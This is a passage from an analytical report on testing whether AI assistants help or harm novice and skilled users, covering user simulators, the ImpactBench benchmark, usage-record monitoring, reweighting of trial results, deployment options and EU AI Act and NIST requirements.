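The novice's wording should come from real novices. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) found that novices who used an assistant to answer exam questions wrote longer messages than experts, with more jargon, often because they copied the exam. Short, simple test questions would not have represented these novices. Letting the assistant guess who is a novice would also be unwise. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) found that when models guessed a user's expertise from a single question, their guesses often changed from one run to the next.

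A paired test measures only the quality of the answers. Novices may get worse answers than experts and still be better off if they would otherwise have guessed. They may also get equally good answers and be worse off if they can't spot the mistakes.

### Simulated users

Developers who want to test whole conversations often have a second model play the user. This is cheap, but simulated users tend to be easier to help than real ones.

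*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who role-played customers of an airline or a shop. An AI customer service agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but did better with most general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start, and they complained less when something went wrong. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from the GPT-4o simulator. A test with simulated users could easily miss the problems of a novice who can't explain what is wrong.

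A simulated user can even predict real people's results less accurately than the chatbot's score alone. When Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user, its results correlated with those of real people at about 0.4, while the chatbots' scores alone correlated at 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama. The simulator rarely made human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training it on real conversations raised the correlation to about 0.64, but a company would first need to record many real users.

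Telling a model to behave like a novice doesn't reliably make it perform like one. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) asked models to answer reading questions as students of low, medium or high ability, and most models' accuracy barely changed. A simulated novice who still knows the right answer is a poor test of whether bad advice would mislead a real novice.

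Simulated users also differ from people in how readily they trust an AI. In an earlier experiment, 50 people had read the start of an AI's answer, worded more or less confidently, and chosen whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave simulated users the same choice. The most accurate simulator's reliance rates were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points, only slightly better than the 27.2-point error from predicting the overall human average every time. Wang and Hu tested fairly old models with downloadable weights on a single task, so the best current models might do better.

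Some groups are harder to simulate than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people complete 18 shopping tasks with an AI agent. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Success rates with simulated users were wrong by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second.

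These errors are probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers grouped tasks by how often simulated users had succeeded in five attempts, so the "hardest" tasks included some on which the simulated users had done badly only by chance. That would affect both groups, so it doesn't explain why the error was larger for one of them. The groups were also defined by dialect rather than skill, and none of these studies compares simulated novices with real ones.

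### ImpactBench

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (October 2026) used simulated users to test how AI models treat people. The benchmark covers 809 behaviours. Of these, 460 are desirable, such as helping a student reason towards an answer, and 349 are undesirable, such as doing the student's work without explaining it. They wrote three scenarios for each behaviour, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, and another model judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

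Across 48,540 conversations, ten recent models showed the desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the undesirable ones 53.1% of the time. They did worst on learning and skill development, at 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked for a thesis statement and an outline, and after some pressure the model supplied the whole essay.

The low scores are a reason to test whether people lose skills when they use these models, but they don't show that anyone has. The simulated users were designed to push the models to fail, so the failure rates don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also point out that they measured the models' behaviour, not its effects on people.

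ImpactBench compares teenagers with adults, but many adults are novices at the task, so this doesn't separate novices from skilled users. A company could adapt the method by writing novice and expert versions of each scenario. It would need people to check the scoring, because the outside experts who reviewed a sample agreed least about whether a model had properly supported learning.

### Usage records after release

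Once its assistant is in use, Alder can look for warning signs in its records. It should compare agents by the skill scores it recorded before they got the assistant, and track at least the following:

- **Abandoned tasks:** agents ask the assistant several questions, then give up or pass the customer to a colleague. Anthropic found more abandonment among apparent novices in Claude Code.
- **Uncorrected errors:** agents send the assistant's wrong drafts without fixing them.
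- **Later rework:** customers come back with the same problem, or senior agents have to repair the work.

Uncorrected errors are the most direct sign that novices can't check the assistant's advice. To measure them, senior agents would have to review a random sample of drafts. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong, and skilled agents fix 70% of these while novices fix 20%. For every 100 drafts, skilled agents would then send 1.5 wrong ones and novices 4.

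Users' ratings can't replace these checks. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people thought the AI had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that an automatic check marked as failures. The automatic check may have been wrong in some cases, but customers also can't see whether the company's database contains the right booking.

Like the Claude Code figures, even good usage records can't prove harm by themselves, because they don't show what people would have done without the AI. In part of the ChatBench study, people answered each question alone before they asked the chatbot. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. An ordinary usage log would contain only the final answers, so nobody could tell which of the wrong ones the person would have got right alone.

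If those two rates applied to everyone, a person who scored 20% alone would score about 61% with the chatbot, and a person who scored 90% alone would fall to about 86%. Someone reading the log would see the second person still well ahead, but could not tell that their score had dropped. The rates probably vary with skill, but Chang and colleagues do not report them separately for weak and strong users.

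Comparing records from before and after the launch is also unreliable. Suppose Alder introduces the assistant in the same month it starts selling a new router, and the share of novices' customers who come back then rises from 14% to 18%. If the share rose from 14% to 17% among novices still waiting for the assistant, the assistant probably accounts for only about 1 point. If it fell to 12% among them, the assistant may account for 6 points. Alder can make this comparison only if it introduces the assistant in stages, ideally in random order.

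Comparing chats with and without the assistant is also unreliable, because novices may turn to it mainly when a case is hard. Records also miss errors that nobody has noticed yet. For example, a customer whose alarm doesn't work on the new phone line may not find out until they press the button.

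## Using the evidence in deployment decisions

A company that relies on someone else's trial rarely has the same mix of users. Take again the invented AI system that adds 10 points to each skilled user's score and costs each novice 8. A trial with 30% novices would find an average gain of 4.6 points. At a company where 70% of users are novices, the same system would do harm on average:

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−8) = 3 − 5.6 = −2.6 points

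The average reaches zero when novices make up about 56% of users, which is the skilled users' gain divided by the sum of that gain and the novices' loss (10 ÷ 18).

### Reweighting a trial

The same reweighting works for the Kenyan results. In the draft, low performers lost 0.09 SD and high performers gained 0.19 SD, so the average effect would be zero if about 68% of users were low performers. A charity whose clients were 80% low performers should expect an average loss of about 0.03 SD. The percentages in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, a 15% gain and a loss of nearly 10%, suggest a break-even share of about 60%. But 15% of a large income is more money than 15% of a small one, so the SD figures are a better guide to total income. Both calculations also rely on the high performers' gain, which may not be real. If it was zero, the adviser would lower average income in any population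 that included low performers.

The weights used to average the effects on skilled and novice users should match the question. Suppose skilled support agents gain 10 points and novices lose 8, and novices are 30% of a company's agents but handle only 20% of its chats. A manager concerned about staff needs the average gain per agent, which is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 4.6 points. A manager concerned about customers needs the average gain per chat, which is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 points.

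Reweighting corrects only for the mix of users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and AI. A different model or task could change the effect on each group. If the trial included nobody as unskilled as the company's newest recruits, reweighting can't show how the AI affects them.

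### Four ways to deploy

Suppose the company has 1,000 users, 300 of them novices. The table shows the total change in their scores under four choices.

| Choice | Total change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | +4,600 points | Each novice loses 8 points |
| Release to a random half first | +2,300 points during the first stage | The other half waits |
| Restrict to skilled users | +7,000 points if the skill test is perfect | Testing, and novices get no help |
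| Redesign for novices | +7,000 points if it removes the loss and skilled users keep their gain | Design, expert time and a new trial |

Releasing a tool to everyone makes most sense where trials of similar work found that novices gained and nobody clearly did worse, as with the office writers and the Argentine adults. It is cheap and helps novices immediately. But those trials measured short tasks done with AI, so they don't support giving the same tool to trainees who must later work without it.

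None of the trials compared a staged release with an immediate one, so the main reason to stage a release is that it produces evidence. Staging also limits the number of people harmed before the company can stop. If the company starts with keen, skilled volunteers, it protects novices for a while but learns nothing about how the AI affects them. Starting with a small random sample of both skilled users and novices is more informative, provided the company decides beforehand what result would make it stop.

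The researchers who ran the trial in Kenya recommend auditing a tool for uneven effects in who uses it, what happens in users' conversations with it, and what users do afterwards. In their trial, an audit would have found the harm only by looking at what business owners did afterwards.

The evidence for restricting access by skill is limited. Ni and colleagues recommend tailoring access to agents' skill instead of a uniform rollout, but they didn't test a tailored one. At Alibaba, the people to protect would have been the top agents, not the novices. Ni and colleagues suggest watching for disruption to top agents' work and ensuring that productivity targets don't lead them to neglect customers. These steps may be enough without taking the tool away.

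Limited evidence supports redesign. The guarded tutor in Turkey prevented most of the harm from the plain chatbot but did not improve exam scores, so giving hints before answers can make a tool safer without making it useful. The checked study materials in the British economics course were cheap to produce, but whether the checking helped is unclear. For business advice, the Kenyan researchers propose giving the AI more information about the user's firm, adding decision checklists and warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins, and referring high-stakes decisions to a person. They have not shown that any of these changes would have prevented the losses.

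Human review is practical only if it is selective. Suppose Alder's novices handle 80,000 chats a week and each review takes three minutes. Reviewing every chat would take 4,000 hours a week. Reviewing only the 5% that involve a risky step, such as moving a customer with an alarm pendant to a new phone line, would take 200 hours, or about five full-time staff.

A redesign that gives hints instead of answers can slow down skilled users. A company could make this version the default and let people switch it off after passing a short test. With or without that option, the original trial tested a different product, so the company needs new evidence that novices are better off.

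### Whose gains and losses count

*AI RMF 1.0*, a guide to managing AI risks from the US government agency NIST, points out that measurements can reveal a trade-off, but that how to resolve it depends on values. Companies could reasonably judge the same results by at least three standards.

One standard is the greatest total benefit. In the example, skilled users gain 7,000 points and novices lose 2,400, so releasing to everyone is better than releasing to nobody. This standard weights every user equally and includes the benefits people miss when a useful tool is withheld. Its weakness is that the people who lose may get nothing in return. An employer can sometimes share the gains, for instance by relaxing novices' targets, but the Kenyan owners who lost income had no claim on those who gained. A company could give novices' losses extra weight because novices have less to spare. In the example,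 a general release would be worse than no release only if each point lost by a novice counted more than about 2.9 times as much as a point gained by a skilled user.

A company could instead require that no group loses more than a set margin, such as Alder's 3 percentage points. Other users' gains then could not justify a larger loss for novices, and anyone can check whether a result meets the limit. But a strict limit can block large benefits. If Alder could neither restrict nor redesign its assistant, the limit would deny 700 skilled agents a 10-point gain to spare 300 novices a 4-point loss. Whether a system passes also depends on how the company defines its groups.

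The remaining standard, informed choice, lets users decide for themselves. Users know things a trial doesn't measure, such as how much they value finishing early. But novices often can't see the harm, as with the Turkish students, and a general warning didn't prevent the losses in Kenya. A useful warning would be more specific, such as "People with test scores like yours gave more wrong answers with the assistant than without it." Informed choice also does little for a pupil whose teacher requires the tool, and doesn't protect a customer who receives an agent's bad advice.

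Informed choice therefore suits adults who choose a tool for their own work and bear the consequences themselves. A limit on group losses is better where novices can't refuse the tool. A redesign that removed the novices' loss at a reasonable cost would be preferable under all three standards, so the choice of standard matters most when no such redesign is available.

### Objections to holding a tool back from novices

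Restricting access can deny help to the people who need it most. Novices gained in most trials while they had the AI, so a general rule that only experts may use it would usually be a mistake. A restriction should be based on evidence that the AI harms novices in a particular task, and should cover only that task. Novices also need a way to regain access, such as a monthly retest.

A ban may not keep novices from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's pilots, some participants in the control groups used it anyway. A trainee who loses access to a company's assistant may turn to a public chatbot that lacks its safeguards.

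Skill tests also misclassify people. Suppose the test in the example misclassifies a fifth of each group. Then 560 of the 700 skilled users get the AI and gain 5,600 points, while 60 novices get it by mistake and lose 480. The total is +5,120, only slightly better than the +4,600 from releasing to everyone. If the test misclassified more than about a quarter of each group, restricting access would produce less total benefit than releasing to everyone. Schooling, age and job title are probably worse guides than a test of the task itself. People near the cutoff could get the guarded version, so that a small scoring error matters less.

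A loss now may be worth a gain later, once novices learn to use the AI well, but making up the loss can take months. If novices lose 8 points a week for eight weeks and then gain 2 points a week, they need another 32 weeks to make up the loss, and those who leave before then never do. A shop owner with falling profits may not be able to wait that long. A company that expects a later gain should say when, and measure performance at that point with and without the AI, in case unaided skill has fallen.

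### When the estimate for novices is negative but uncertain

Suppose Alder runs a pilot with 100 novices and gives half of them the assistant. The estimated effect is −2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +2.

If Alder had no reason beforehand to expect one size of effect over another, it could turn the estimate into rough probabilities. The table shows the average effect on novices in each case.

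| | Loss over 3 points | Smaller loss | Gain | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 31% | 53% | 16% | |
| Give novices the assistant now | −4.28 | −1.59 | +1.05 | −2.00 |
| Hold it back from novices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run a perfect trial, then decide | 0 | 0 | +1.05 | +0.17 |

Withholding the assistant from novices is better than giving it to them now. A perfect trial would be better still, because Alder would then release the assistant to novices only if it helped them. The trial is worth 0.17 points per novice, the difference between the last two rows.

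To compare this with the cost of a trial, suppose Alder has 2,000 novices, will use this version for a year, and values each point at £100 per novice. The value of a perfect trial then depends on the pilot's estimate and how uncertain that estimate is.

| Estimated effect on novices | 95% interval | Chance that novices gain | Value of a perfect trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −12 to −4 | Almost none | About £0 |
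| −2 | −6 to +2 | 16% | £33,000 |
| −0.5 | −4.4 to +3.4 | 40% | £115,000 |
| −2 | −14 to +10 | 37% | £305,000 |

Because a real trial has errors of its own, a further trial of 400 novices after the pilot's result of −2 (−6 to +2) would be worth about £24,000 instead of £33,000. Checking 20 chats per agent would take 400 hours and cost £10,000 at £25 an hour, so the trial would probably be worthwhile. It would be worth far more if the pilot had been very imprecise, and would waste money if the pilot had already shown a large loss.

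Further evidence has value only if it could change the decision. Suppose Alder had to release the assistant to everyone or to nobody, with 30% novices and a 10-point gain for skilled agents. If Alder judges by total benefit, it should release the assistant unless novices lose more than 23 points each. The pilot makes a loss that large extremely unlikely, so another trial would be pointless. But if Alder will not accept a loss of more than 3 points in any group, there is a 31% chance that the assistant exceeds that limit, and another trial could show whether it does.

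These calculations treat all mistakes as equally serious. Alder can correct a wrong bill, but it may not be able to put things right with a customer whose alarm fails. It should have someone review advice about alarms, whatever the average effect on novices.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not require companies to compare a system's effects on novices and experts. Its testing rules cover only "high-risk" systems, such as some used in education and employment, and they don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a July 2026 amendment moved the start date for systems used in the sensitive areas the Act lists from August 2026 to December 2027. The start date is August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*.

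The rules on managing risk come closest to requiring suppliers to consider novices. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires companies that supply high-risk systems to consider the knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the "deployer", meaning the organisation or person using the system. They must test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance, and consider whether it is likely to harm under-18s or other vulnerable groups. A supplier could decide that testing with novices is the best way to meet these duties, but the article doesn't require it. The article covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a shop owner's lost profit would probably fall outside it.

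Two other provisions call for results by group, but apparently not for novice and expert users. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions to describe performance, "when appropriate", for the people or groups "on which the system is intended to be used". The European Commission's *Annex IV* calls for similar figures in the technical documentation. For software that ranks job applicants, this wording most naturally refers to the applicants, not the recruiters who use it. A pupil with an AI tutor, however, could arguably be both the user and the person on whom the school uses it.

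Many learning tools will fall outside these rules anyway. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* lists as high-risk a learning assistant whose reports help a teacher decide final grades, but not a language app that students choose to use for informal practice. It also lists AI that recommends beginner or advanced classes. According to the Commission's *Employment*, AI that makes decisions affecting terms of work may be high-risk too. A company that uses AI to decide which employees are skilled enough for a tool should therefore check whether the rules cover the AI making that decision.

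One duty does refer to staff skill and isn't limited to high-risk systems. Under the amended Article 4, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), suppliers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI, taking account of their knowledge, experience and training. The article doesn't require them to test who benefits from a system, or require anyone to reach a particular level of understanding.

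### What NIST advises

The voluntary framework from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises organisations to record the types of people who will use a system, assess operators' proficiency, and ensure that evaluations with people represent the relevant population. It also notes that users range from AI experts to people new to technology. Its only statement about separate results for different groups is that measurements of accuracy "may include disaggregation of results for different data segments".

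The accompanying advice in NIST's *Measure* is more specific. It suggests analysing how actual users differ from intended ones, which is the information needed to reweight a trial. It also recommends breaking down results by "race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability, region". This list doesn't seem to include skill at the task, because "ability" probably means disability here, but the categories are examples, so a company could add baseline skill. NIST separately suggests measuring the competence and experience of people who work with AI, but doesn't recommend comparing the AI's effects at different levels.

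myctrl.tools' *MAP-3* also recommends testing human proficiency separately from the AI's abilities and monitoring the results people achieve with the AI. A company could do both and still report only an average.

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). A notice in the document says the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The notice doesn't mention any plan to add guidance on testing systems separately with users of different skill levels.
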